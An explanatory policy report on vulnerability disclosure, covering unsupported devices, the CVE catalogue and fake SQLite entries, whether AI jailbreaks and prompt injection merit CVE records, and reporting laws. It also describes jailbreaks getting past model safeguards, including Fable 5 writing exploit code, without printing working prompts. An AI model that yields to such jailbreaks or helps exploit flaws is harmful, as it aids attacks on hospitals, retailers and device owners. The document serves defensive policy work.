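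The order does not cover businesses or households. CISA, the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre encourage other organisations to follow the same steps, but those organisations, like D-Link's customers, are free to ignore the advice. A government could hardly compile an inventory of every home router, so quarantine by internet providers is probably the strongest measure for households that would work at scale.

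### Stating the support period at sale

Buyers can plan for the end of support only if they know when it will come. The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act requires makers to publish a contact for vulnerability reports and the minimum period for which they will provide security updates, with an end date. They can't shorten the period later. The law sets no minimum length for the period, so a maker can comply by promising a very short one.

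The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will go further from December 2027. Makers will have to support most products for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. They will also have to state, at the time of purchase, the month and year when support ends.

Suppose a shop sells two cameras, one for £40 with support until the end of 2027 and one for £60 with support until the end of 2031. Someone who buys in December 2026 pays about £40 per year of updates for the first camera and £12 for the second. Without the dates, the first looks like the better deal. But a date on a web page won't help a tenant who inherits the camera from the previous occupant or people who already own devices, and it doesn't guarantee that the maker will still exist in 2031.

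### Publishing when no fix will come

The finder of a flaw can ordinarily wait for the fix and then publish, but waiting achieves nothing by itself when no fix is coming. Publication lets owners disconnect the device and network operators block attacks on it, but attackers also learn what to target.

Which effect is larger depends on how many owners will act. Suppose that attackers would hijack a share p of the devices if the flaw stayed secret. After publication, a share a of owners disconnect in time, and attackers hijack a share q of the devices that remain. Publication reduces the total number of hijacked devices if:

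(1 − a) × q < p

If 20% of owners disconnect their devices after a flaw is published, publication reduces total risk only if the risk to each remaining owner rises by less than a quarter. If 90% disconnect, that risk could rise almost tenfold and the total would still fall. Publication is therefore easier to justify for an insulin pump, whose maker and doctors can reach most patients, than for a cheap router. But in both cases the people who never hear the warning bear the extra risk, so total risk should not be the only consideration.

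D-Link's record contains evidence for both sides. In November 2024, attackers began exploiting a flaw in its discontinued storage devices within days of the company disclosing it. When D-Link announced the flaw in its six router models the same month, it credited the finder but withheld the technical details. PC Perspective thought this probably wouldn't stop attackers, since they could work out the flaw themselves. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw in the old DSL gateways before D-Link confirmed which models were affected, so secrecy could no longer protect the owners and a warning could only help them.

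The finder can publish a notice without including working attack code. A notice that lists the affected models, how serious the flaw is and how to block an attack gives owners nearly everything they can use. Working attack code mainly helps attackers, and the usual argument for releasing it, that it pushes the maker to produce a fix, doesn't apply when no fix is coming. Network defenders may need more detail to recognise an attack, which the finder could share with them privately.

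### How the responses apply to AI models

Someone who finds a jailbreak that the developer can't repair faces a similar choice, but the available responses depend on who runs the model.

| Response | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to users | Customers can move sensitive work elsewhere | Businesses can add their own filter, but an attacker has no reason to |
| Blocking | The provider can block the technique or close accounts | A website can take down the file, but existing copies still work |
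| Replacement | The provider can move everyone to a new version | Each user decides whether to download one |
| Recall | The provider can switch the model off | The developer can't retrieve the copies |
| Ordered removal | A government can order the provider to act | A government can enforce an order only against users it can find |

A downloaded open-weight model resembles a router whose support has ended, because nothing the developer does later changes the copy. In some ways the model is harder to deal with. Researchers can find vulnerable routers by scanning the internet and infected ones by the traffic they send. But a model can run on a private computer with no internet connection, so nobody can count the copies or quarantine them.

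The owner's interests also differ. The owner of a hijacked router would normally want it fixed, but someone who downloads a model to get help with a cyberattack wants its safeguards to fail. Even if the developer released a perfect replacement, that person could go back to the old copy. Warning such users therefore protects no one, and the share of them who disconnect is zero in the formula for publication.

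Most people who run open-weight models are not attackers, and some of them need to be warned about flaws that will not be patched. A bank that uses one of these models in a customer service chatbot can put a separate filter in front of it or choose another model. According to *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), FAR.AI reports vulnerabilities to the developer when a patch is possible and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community, so that businesses, policymakers and other researchers have the information they need to make decisions.

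This is a good reason to publish that a model's safeguards fail and what kind of harm could follow. As with a hosted model, the finder should keep the working prompts from the public, because they will work on every unmodified copy for as long as anyone keeps the file. The finder can still share them with the people who build filters.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it from everyone within minutes, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5. This is like a recall in which every customer returns the product at once. But customers lose the service just as quickly, and a hospital or software company that has built the model into its work may have no replacement ready. Withdrawal also can't take back answers the model has already given.

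Providers can block individual jailbreaks, but probably never all of them. If the lack of a complete fix justified a recall, no provider could keep any model in service. A recall decision has to depend on how much harm a particular jailbreak could do and how soon the provider can block it. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets graders raise the level of a jailbreak that has no near-term mitigation.

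The two medical recalls suggest how to weigh such a decision. The insulin pump flaw could kill patients, who could switch pumps fairly easily, so Medtronic took the pumps back. Removing a pacemaker would have required surgery, so patients kept theirs. By the same reasoning, a provider should withdraw a model if a jailbreak gives real help with mass-casualty weapons and nothing else stops it, but not if the jailbreak only produces insulting poems. The comparison is imperfect because a patient bears most of the risk of keeping a pacemaker and can consent to it, while the possible victims of a jailbroken model may never have used it and have no say in the decision.

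A provider can also withdraw a single ability and leave the rest of the model running. Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to block requests for help with exploiting vulnerabilities, penetration testing and similar work until it can better restrict that help to people it knows will use it properly. Security professionals, who do this work every day, lose something useful for the same reason the quarantined households do: the provider can't separate harmless use from dangerous use. An appeal process or verified accounts would reduce that loss.

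### Testing, staged release and protecting the targets

Hosted providers should retest every known jailbreak before releasing each new version, but this matters even more for open-weight models, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Struppek and colleagues found that a publicly known flaw in a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek persisted in its successor.

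Passing such a test shows only that the known techniques fail. Someone may eventually find a jailbreak that works, so a developer that can never recall its model should also ask what the model could help someone do if every safeguard failed. If it could help cause severe harm, better refusals won't be enough, and the developer should remove the capability or keep the model on its own computers.

A staged release gives testers time to find flaws while the developer can still act on them. The developer could first offer a model to a small group, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, then to the public as a hosted service, and publish the files only after outside testers had spent several months on it. Each stage brings in more people who might find a flaw. The developer also has to decide in advance which findings would stop the release, because competitors and customers will be pressing it to publish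 the files by then. Researchers and small companies would have to wait some months longer for a model they could study and adapt, which is a real loss if the model turns out to be harmless.

Nobody can withdraw the open-weight models already released, so the remaining defence is to protect whatever an attacker might use them against. Defenders get some warning because dangerous abilities tend to appear first in closed models. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading models in overall capability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

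Software companies can use closed models to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers have open models that are as good. Nobody will write fixes for unsupported devices, so their owners have to replace them. CISA gave federal agencies 18 months to remove their unsupported edge devices, which is more than twice as long as the gap Epoch AI measured between closed and open models, and most other owners have no deadline.

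## Recording flaws in a shared catalogue

Owners can replace an unsafe router only if they know it is unsafe. The maker may post a warning on its website, but a hospital with equipment from 200 makers can't check all their websites every day. It needs software that compares its equipment with a shared catalogue of flaws, and most such software relies on the CVE catalogue.

### From identifier to alert

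When the camera maker and the finder of the hidden password are ready to publish, they need a CVE identifier. It comes from a numbering authority, an organisation authorised to assign identifiers for a defined range of products or findings. Many makers assign them for their own products, while coordinators and bounty companies assign them for the flaws they handle. The CVE Program had more than 400 numbering authorities in 40 countries by its 25th anniversary. If the camera maker isn't a numbering authority, the finder can ask a coordinator or MITRE, an authority of last resort.

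Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority closest to the product, usually its maker, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds that one does, another authority must assign the identifier within a further 72 hours. A maker also loses its first chance if it imposes terms that would restrict publication of the record. The confidentiality agreements in the private AI bounties would probably count as such terms.

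Once the flaw and its identifier are public, the authority has 72 hours to publish the record. The record must name at least one product that is or may be affected and give the type or cause of the flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, has traditionally added a CVSS score and the names of affected products in a standard format. Scanning tools match those names against the equipment on a network and alert the people who manage it.

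If attackers use the flaw, CISA can add it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. An entry needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. Few flaws meet these criteria, so the catalogue helps an administrator with thousands of alerts decide which to fix first.

### How many identifiers a flaw needs

Numbering authorities mainly ask whether someone could fix one problem without fixing the other. Applied to the camera, the rules work like this:

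| Situation | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| The password comes from a software kit used in a camera, a doorbell and a baby monitor | One for all three products |
| The camera also has a faulty video page that needs its own fix | Two |
| Two makers made the same mistake in code they wrote separately | Two |
| Nobody can tell whether two products share the faulty code | One for each product |
| Nobody can tell whether two faults in one camera need separate fixes | One |
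| An older, unsupported camera has the same flaw as the current model | One for both |

If one flaw has two identifiers, staff may install the fix and then spend a day looking for a second fix that doesn't exist. Giving two flaws the same identifier is more dangerous, because staff may fix one and mark both as done. The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues* attributes these mistakes to typing errors, poor research into which products share code, and authorities that don't talk to each other.

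The rules also cover two problems common in connected devices. Authorities should normally treat a factory setting that gives attackers immediate access as a vulnerability, and this would include many of the passwords Mirai used. They may make an exception for a default that is widely known and consistently documented, so a maker could argue that a password printed in every manual doesn't count. Authorities should also assign identifiers to flaws in products that no longer get fixes, with a tag that marks the product as unsupported.

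### Where connected devices fit badly

A single identifier for a flaw in shared code keeps the count right but can hide affected products. The record for the password might name only the chip maker's software kit. A search for the doorbell's brand would then find nothing, and a scanner that identifies the doorbell only by brand would miss the flaw.

Speakers at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) described the same difficulty with software. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat, which sells products built on open-source code, said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component to the products that contain it. Olandt recommended adding a standard reference to each component's source in the software bill of materials, the list of components in a product. This would help with the doorbell if its maker had such a list.

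Some products can't be named properly. The vehicle tracker that Copper Horse found on Walmart's website had no brand, so a record could describe it only by its appearance or components.

Other flaws never reach the catalogue because nobody asks for an entry. Participation in CVE is voluntary, and the rules recommend publishing a flaw that could cause significant harm but don't require it. A maker can fix its cameras without telling anyone. A camera with no CVE entries may therefore be less safe than one with ten, because its maker may not look for flaws or admit to them. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that authorities of last resort often have to decide with incomplete information, while the suppliers who could check it are overloaded.

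### Funding, backlogs and European alternatives

In April 2025 the US government contract that pays MITRE to run CVE came within a day of lapsing before CISA extended it by 11 months. The episode led to the launch of the CVE Foundation on 16 April 2025 as an alternative home for the programme. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, several governments outside the United States and dozens of companies have pledged support for the foundation.

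The extension ran out around March 2026, but the list stayed open, and the rules that took effect in August still describe MITRE as the programme's secretariat. The programme's leaders disagree about how secure its future is. Katie Noble, a board member who works at Intel, warned that it couldn't make real progress at its current pace and with its current tools, according to SC Media's *AI, funding concerns threaten future of CVE program* (2026). Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said in August that the programme "will find a way to scale", according to OODA Loop's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*.

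The NVD has already cut back on the detail it adds to entries. NIST (2026) announced that submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that a backlog from early 2024 remained even though staff had processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, a record. Since 15 April 2026, staff have given priority to flaws listed in CISA's exploited catalogue, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software it classes as critical. Other flaws still appear in the database, but NIST has set no date for adding their scores or product names. It moved about 29,000 older entries into a category called "Not Scheduled".

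The 2025 rate of 3,500 entries a month would have covered about a fifth of the new entries Epoch AI counted in November 2026. Harold Booth of NIST said in April that the team's "ability to keep up is just not there" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026)).

This arrangement is likely to serve owners of home devices poorly. A flaw in a cheap baby monitor fits none of the three groups until attackers use it, and the owner needed the warning weeks before that. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the numbering authority has supplied one, which removes a check on makers that underrate their own flaws. Anyone can still email NIST to request a score or product details, but few baby monitor owners will do so.

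Europe has begun to build alternatives. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. A separate initiative, GCVE, issues its own identifiers but links them to existing ones. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists CVE-2024-3303 as GCVE-0-2024-3303. A second list would protect users if American funding failed. But if the lists numbered flaws without cross-references, they would bring back the confusion that CVE was created to end.

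### The invented entries

In late July 2026, dozens of alarming entries appeared for SQLite, a small database engine built into phones, browsers and many connected devices. Berger (2026) describes in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* how researchers at the software security company JFrog checked six of them. They compared each claim with SQLite's source code, built the versions said to be vulnerable and ran the supplied attack code with a tool that detects memory errors.

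None of the attacks worked. One entry placed the flaw in a function that did not yet exist in the SQLite version in question. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines. A third described a fix in a file that had not changed between the two releases. JFrog then audited all 55 advisories from the same GitHub account and concluded that 54 were invented and one described a real bug. JFrog also ran the text through an AI detector, but the detector's result is much weaker evidence than the references to nonexistent code.

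The NVD had listed two of the six at 9.8 out of 10, and Red Hat at first gave one of these a 10. Those scores measured how bad each flaw would be if its description were true. MITRE's public form doesn't verify who is submitting, and nobody has to reproduce the flaw at any later step. Berger argues that NVD analysts caught such errors until their detailed work largely stopped in February 2024.

MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026). If so, the one real bug may have lost its identifier too. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, explained that authorities that handle other people's products work on an honour system because they often lack the money or equipment to check reports. In a post on the SQLite User Forum (2026), a user complained that MITRE accepts entries from anyone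 without validation but demands a lot of validation before removing one.

Spending two hours checking each entry would take MITRE and the other authorities about 144 people working eight hours every day of the week, at November's rate of about 574 entries a day. It would take less work to hold back only requests from unknown senders, until the product's developers had had a few days to object. SQLite's developers could have spotted these fakes quickly. The delay would matter more when a maker never answers, so an entry should still go ahead if the maker doesn't reply.

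Fake entries waste the time of everyone who relies on the catalogue, and Berger warns that an AI agent told to repair a listed flaw might change sound code while looking for a function that doesn't exist. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets stricter terms for large AI companies that want to number the flaws their models find, requiring reproducible evidence and a human check. If the product's maker is a numbering authority, the company must leave the numbering to the maker. Otherwise, it must give the maker 72 hours to choose an authority. The pilot will run for six months.

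### Which AI flaws get a CVE

An attacker could obtain the contents of a private discussion on GitLab, a service for managing software projects, by planting an instruction in text that one of its AI features would read. The flaw's record, CVE-2024-3303, lists the affected versions, so an administrator could look up the installed version and update it, as with any other software flaw. CISA added an assessment, reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, that records no known attacks but rates the technical impact as total.

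CVE's rules require authorities to judge a flaw by its security impact, such as whether it gives an attacker access to something, and forbid them to accept or refuse it solely because the product uses AI. In October 2025 the programme's AI working group presented the CVE Board (2025) with a draft playbook covering planted instructions and flaws in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications built around models rather than in the models themselves.

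| Problem | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| A product leaks private data after reading a planted instruction | CVE for the product |
| Opening a downloaded model file runs an attacker's code | CVE for the software that opens the file |
| Someone persuades a chatbot to give a harmful answer | Usually no CVE |
| An attacker has deliberately hidden a backdoor in a model file | Disputed, but the rules allow one |
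| A flaw exists only on the provider's own servers | Depends on the provider |

One rule counts heavily against recording jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. Authorities should not normally count a way of getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, and a safety classifier fits that description well. The rule makes exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective or contain a specific error, so a programming mistake that switched the classifier off for some customers could still be recorded.

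Other parts of the rules support assigning identifiers to jailbreaks. CVE's definition, like CERT/CC's, extends to breaches of an implied security policy, and an authority that is unsure should lean towards assigning an identifier. The outcome therefore depends on who decides, and for ChatGPT, OpenAI decides first. It is a numbering authority, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and false answers (OpenAI, 2025). It generally assigns identifiers for software it distributes, not for problems on its own servers. A finder who has already published could ask the supervising body to reconsider, but would have to persuade it that the jailbreak is a security problem.

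*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) identified only one entry in the NVD, as of September 2022, that concerned a flaw in a machine-learning model. It involved an email filter from the company Proofpoint that gave attackers enough information to copy the model and get around the filter. In *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, the security company Expel says it now tracks more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products. The two figures measure different things, since most flaws in an AI product have little to do with its model.

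### Whether to widen the definition

In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that a catalogue limited to security leaves out many failures that people most need to report. They would count any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and scope as a flaw. Developers would state that purpose in a public document called an extended model card. When someone reported a departure from that purpose, an adjudication process would determine whether the report was valid.

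Suppose the card for a medical screening tool states that it is equally accurate for men and women, and a finder shows that it misses 5% of cases in men and 12% in women. The problem doesn't qualify for a CVE entry because no attacker is involved and no data has leaked. It is a flaw under the wider definition, though, and doctors could adjust how they use the tool while the developer works on the problem.

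A definition tied to purpose also helps separate flaws from ordinary errors. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed email is worth little compared with a report of an easy method that gets any email past the filter. Cattell and Ghosh want statistical evidence for this reason. They also point out that hosted models are hard to put in CVE because users often can't see which version they have, and nobody can reproduce a problem after the provider has repaired it.

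The main weakness of the proposal is that developers would write the standard by which others judge them. A careful company that published detailed goals would have more flaws on record than one that promised very little. Adjudicators would need to consider what users could reasonably expect as well as what the card promised. Judging reports can be hard even with a clear rulebook. In Facebook's moderation system, as Cattell and Ghosh describe it, an outsider may mistake a tolerable error for a broken rule, and the company can dismiss a valid report with statistics that nobody else can check. In a later note, AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell called the process mostly untested. The DEF CON trial with the OLMo model tested parts of it.

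NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues the opposite. NVIDIA, a chip company that also publishes models, proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether an identifier would help users find and fix a problem in that particular model rather than restate a weakness all models share. It thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. It suggests a possible exception for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training, because users can identify the bad file and stop using it.

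NVIDIA is right that an entry reading "this model can be jailbroken" would be useless, since it is true of every model. Its argument that a jailbroken model is only applying its parameters as trained is less convincing. Faulty camera software also runs exactly as written, and people call it faulty because it does something the maker promised it wouldn't. The answer to NVIDIA's second question is also different for some open-weight models. If version 2 resists a specific jailbreak that works on version 1, a bank running version 1 can use an identifier to learn what to replace and with what, so flaws of this kind would fit CVE best.

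A separate catalogue makes more sense for hosted models. CVE was already short of staff without the added work of judging harmful answers, and its tools rely on a product version that a user can check. StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* raised a similar objection to an earlier CISA proposal to track flaws in AI models in a CVE-like system, arguing that unpredictable AI behaviour would add to the noise that CVE already produces. A separate catalogue could still link to a CVE record when a jailbreak also exploits a software flaw.

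### The existing AI catalogues

Several organisations already collect information about AI failures. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) classifies weaknesses by where in a model's development they arise. Journalists, researchers and members of the public submit events to the AI Incident Database, whose editors review each one. MITRE ATLAS describes the methods attackers use against AI and includes case studies. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that draws largely on news reports.

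The table is based on Longpre and colleagues' comparison of reporting systems, except for the last column, which is a judgement based on what each system records.

| Catalogue | What people can report | Fields (required / total) | Coordinates with other bodies | Reports can become public | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 / 13–19 | No | Yes | Developers and testers |
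| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 7 / 19 | No | Yes | Researchers and journalists |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 / 53 | Yes | No | Security teams |
| OECD monitor | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 7 / 29 | Yes | Yes | Governments |

Piao and colleagues compared AI vendors' policies with the 1,130 incidents in the AI Incident Database up to the end of 2024. They linked 320 of the incidents to 47 vendors. Most concerned harmful or misleading content, whereas the vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical attacks. The database therefore records many of the failures that vendors don't accept through their reporting channels. It is less useful for estimating how common those failures are, because it omits incidents that no journalist or user noticed.

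For comparison, CVE had about 327,000 records in spring 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The lack of a common language matters more than size. Longpre and colleagues found that the AI catalogues sort harms into incompatible categories, so nobody can simply merge them. Developers also have no shared identifier to check whether a jailbreak reported today is the same one a competitor fixed in June.

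The disclosure centre that Longpre and Appel support could fill that gap. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes it as a kind of public clearinghouse for known flaws and for what developers have done about them.

### A sample jailbreak record

This record for the imaginary chatbot assumes that the provider followed the proposed 45-day timetable and that a coordinator tested other developers' models.

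| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | JAILBREAK-2026-0001 |
| Affected models | Example Chat 5.1 and 5.2, on the website and through the programming interface |
| Dates affected | From release until 2 December 2026 |
| Other developers | One other hosted model affected; repaired on 9 December 2026 |
| Class of harm | Help with cyberattacks |
| Severity | CJS-2, graded on 10 November 2026 against three named models |
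| Success rate | 18 of 20 before the repair (70% to 97%); 0 of 400 after it (0% to 1%) |
| Status | Temporary block on 9 November; repaired on 2 December |
| Known misuse | None found in logs from 1 August to 2 December 2026 |
| Next retest | Before the release of version 5.3, and by 2 March 2027 at the latest |
| Technique | Withheld; the provider and the coordinator hold a copy |
| Published | 18 December 2026 |

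CVE's counting rules would need to change to cover jailbreaks. Different developers' models don't share code and need separate repairs, so under the present rules a jailbreak that works on eight services could get eight identifiers. Other developers need to know that it is the same technique. One identifier for the technique, with a separate status for each model, would make that clear. A reworded version could keep the same identifier if the existing repair blocks it, and get a new one if not.

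Because the sample record withholds the technique, a finder who reads it can't tell whether it describes the jailbreak they just discovered. CVE rarely has this problem. The coordinator would have to compare new reports with its private copies and tell finders when theirs was already listed. It would also have to reproduce each jailbreak before publishing, because outsiders couldn't expose an invented entry by reading the code, as JFrog did.

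### Who would act on it

Customers can't patch a hosted model, and the provider has already fixed a flaw by the time its record appears. CVE's rules could help decide whether an entry is still worthwhile. Under those rules, authorities should publish a flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk.

Some customers would need to act. A bank may have built its chatbot on an older version that the provider still offers but hasn't repaired, and the bank would learn from the list of affected models that it needed to switch versions. According to *Policy Pulse*, testers at the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. A company using the model in its own product would want to know when the provider had blocked the technique and who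 had confirmed the fix.

Other developers could ask the coordinator to test their models. Buyers could compare how long providers take to fix flaws, but entry totals could mislead them because a provider that invites reports will have more entries than one that ignores them. Independent testers could use the retest date to check whether an old jailbreak had come back.

If the catalogue recorded every jailbreak, a few testers using software like FAR.AI's could add so many within a week that the serious entries would be hard to find. The catalogue could instead publish a full record only when a jailbreak is severe, affects more than one developer, remains unrepaired at the deadline or works on an open-weight model that people can replace. For the rest, each provider could publish quarterly totals by class of harm and repair time.

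## Notifying governments

Flaws are usually catalogued after they have been fixed. Governments often want to know about a flaw earlier, while attackers can still use it, so that officials can warn hospitals and power companies. Some places now require device makers to notify the government within a day or two. AI laws require reports of different events. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to take its newest models offline over a jailbreak that none of those laws would have required anyone to report.

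### The European rule for devices

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products and software to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects a product's security. The maker files one report through an online tool described in ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the platform sends the report simultaneously to ENISA and to the national response team in the country where the maker has its main establishment.

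Suppose the camera maker learns at 9:00 on a Monday that a botnet is using the hidden password. It must send an early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday, but only has to indicate that it is dealing with a reportable event and list the member states where it sells the camera. A fuller notification is due by 9:00 on Thursday. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available or, for a severe incident, one month after the fuller notification. The maker must also inform affected users, but it can choose whom to tell based on the risk and need not make a public announcement.

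If only a good-faith researcher has used the password, the maker does not have to report the flaw, because the Act's preamble exempts flaws found through testing without malicious intent.

There is little public evidence from the first three months, and most of it concerns the preparations. The platform was not yet running on 29 June, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026). On 19 August, 23 days before the deadline, ENISA had issued instructions but not the final web address for filing reports, according to *Reminder* (2026) by the Slovenian certification body SIQ. Many companies were also unprepared. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, a higher share than the year before. A low number of reports in the first year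 could therefore mean that attacks are rare or that makers don't know they have to report them.

### China's rule and the fear of misuse

China has required earlier reports since 1 September 2021. A maker must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a vulnerability in its product within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The rules also restrict publication before a fix and forbid sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

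The ministry has enforced its claim to early notice. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered the Log4Shell vulnerability in November 2021 and reported it to the software's developers, as coordinated disclosure recommends. The next month the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

A state that receives reports of unfixed flaws could use them in attacks. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shares the reports with bodies that include part of the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rule probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of zero-days. Neither finding proves that a particular report was used in an attack,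 but the sharing gives state hackers a way to get the reports.

European researchers raised the same concern about their own governments in October 2023, when dozens of security experts signed an open letter about the draft Cyber Resilience Act. The letter warned that the Act would give many agencies a running list of unfixed flaws, which could be stolen or used for spying. The final Act lets a national team cite security grounds to delay passing a notification to its counterparts in other countries, and the European Commission has issued a separate legal act on when teams may do so.

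The European reporting trigger is also much safer than the Chinese one. Any flaw that a maker must report in Europe is already known to at least one attacker, so the report reveals less dangerous new information. In China, the ministry can learn of a flaw that only the finder and the maker know about.

### What AI developers must report

The device laws and the main AI laws differ in what sets off the duty to report.

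| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | National response team and ENISA | Reporting duty in force since 11 September 2026 |
| China's vulnerability rules | Any vulnerability in the maker's product | 2 days | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | In force since September 2021 |
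| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
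| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's files or a loss of control over the model, if either injures or kills someone, as well as some cases in which a model deceives its developer and any harm from a "catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and if the model plays one of a few specified roles in it, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

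Members of the public can also file these reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

The EU's reporting duty applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The code of practice, which most leading American developers have signed but Meta has not, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory must make a first report within two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that has not signed still has the duty and must satisfy the AI Office in some other way.

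### Three cases

In the first of three hypothetical cases, a researcher finds the chatbot wording from the opening example and tells only the provider. In the second, criminals use the same wording to break into a retailer and steal customer records. In the third, they use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and three patients die. A chatbot used only through a website is generally not a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, so the last two rows of the table apply the device laws to an equivalent flaw in the camera.

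| Law | Found by a researcher | Used to steal data | Contributes to three deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No report | No report | Probably no report |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No report | No report | Probably no report |
| EU AI Act and code | No report | Probably 5 days, if the breach is serious | 10 days, or 2 if the disruption is serious and irreversible |
| Cyber Resilience Act (camera) | No report | 24 hours | 24 hours |
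| China's rules (camera) | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |

Surprisingly, California's law probably would not require the developer to report the third case. The attack killed three people, far fewer than the 50 in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and human criminals directed it, so the model did not act without oversight. A lawyer could argue that the same technique might have killed more people elsewhere, but a developer that did not report the case would have a good defence. New York's law sets a shorter deadline, but its definitions are similar and would exclude the same case.

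The AI laws work like accident reporting, which helps regulators learn from a disaster, while the Cyber Resilience Act is designed more to give warning of an attack in progress. The retailer and the hospital need that warning while the attackers are still at work, and 15 days is too long. A state could close most of the gap by amending its AI law to also require a report when there is evidence that someone is using a jailbreak in a serious crime.

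None of the AI laws requires anyone to report the researcher's finding, yet the US government took its most drastic action against an AI model in a case of this kind.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic had repeatedly warned that models of this class had hacking skills too dangerous for the general public, and it presented Fable 5 as a version with safeguards strong enough for general use. Within days, Amazon researchers found a way past some of those safeguards. The model did software security work that it was supposed to refuse, and in one instance it wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

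*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the fullest independent account of the episode, reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about its finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy added that the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models were a concern, not only Anthropic's. It is unclear whether Amazon had begun its tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

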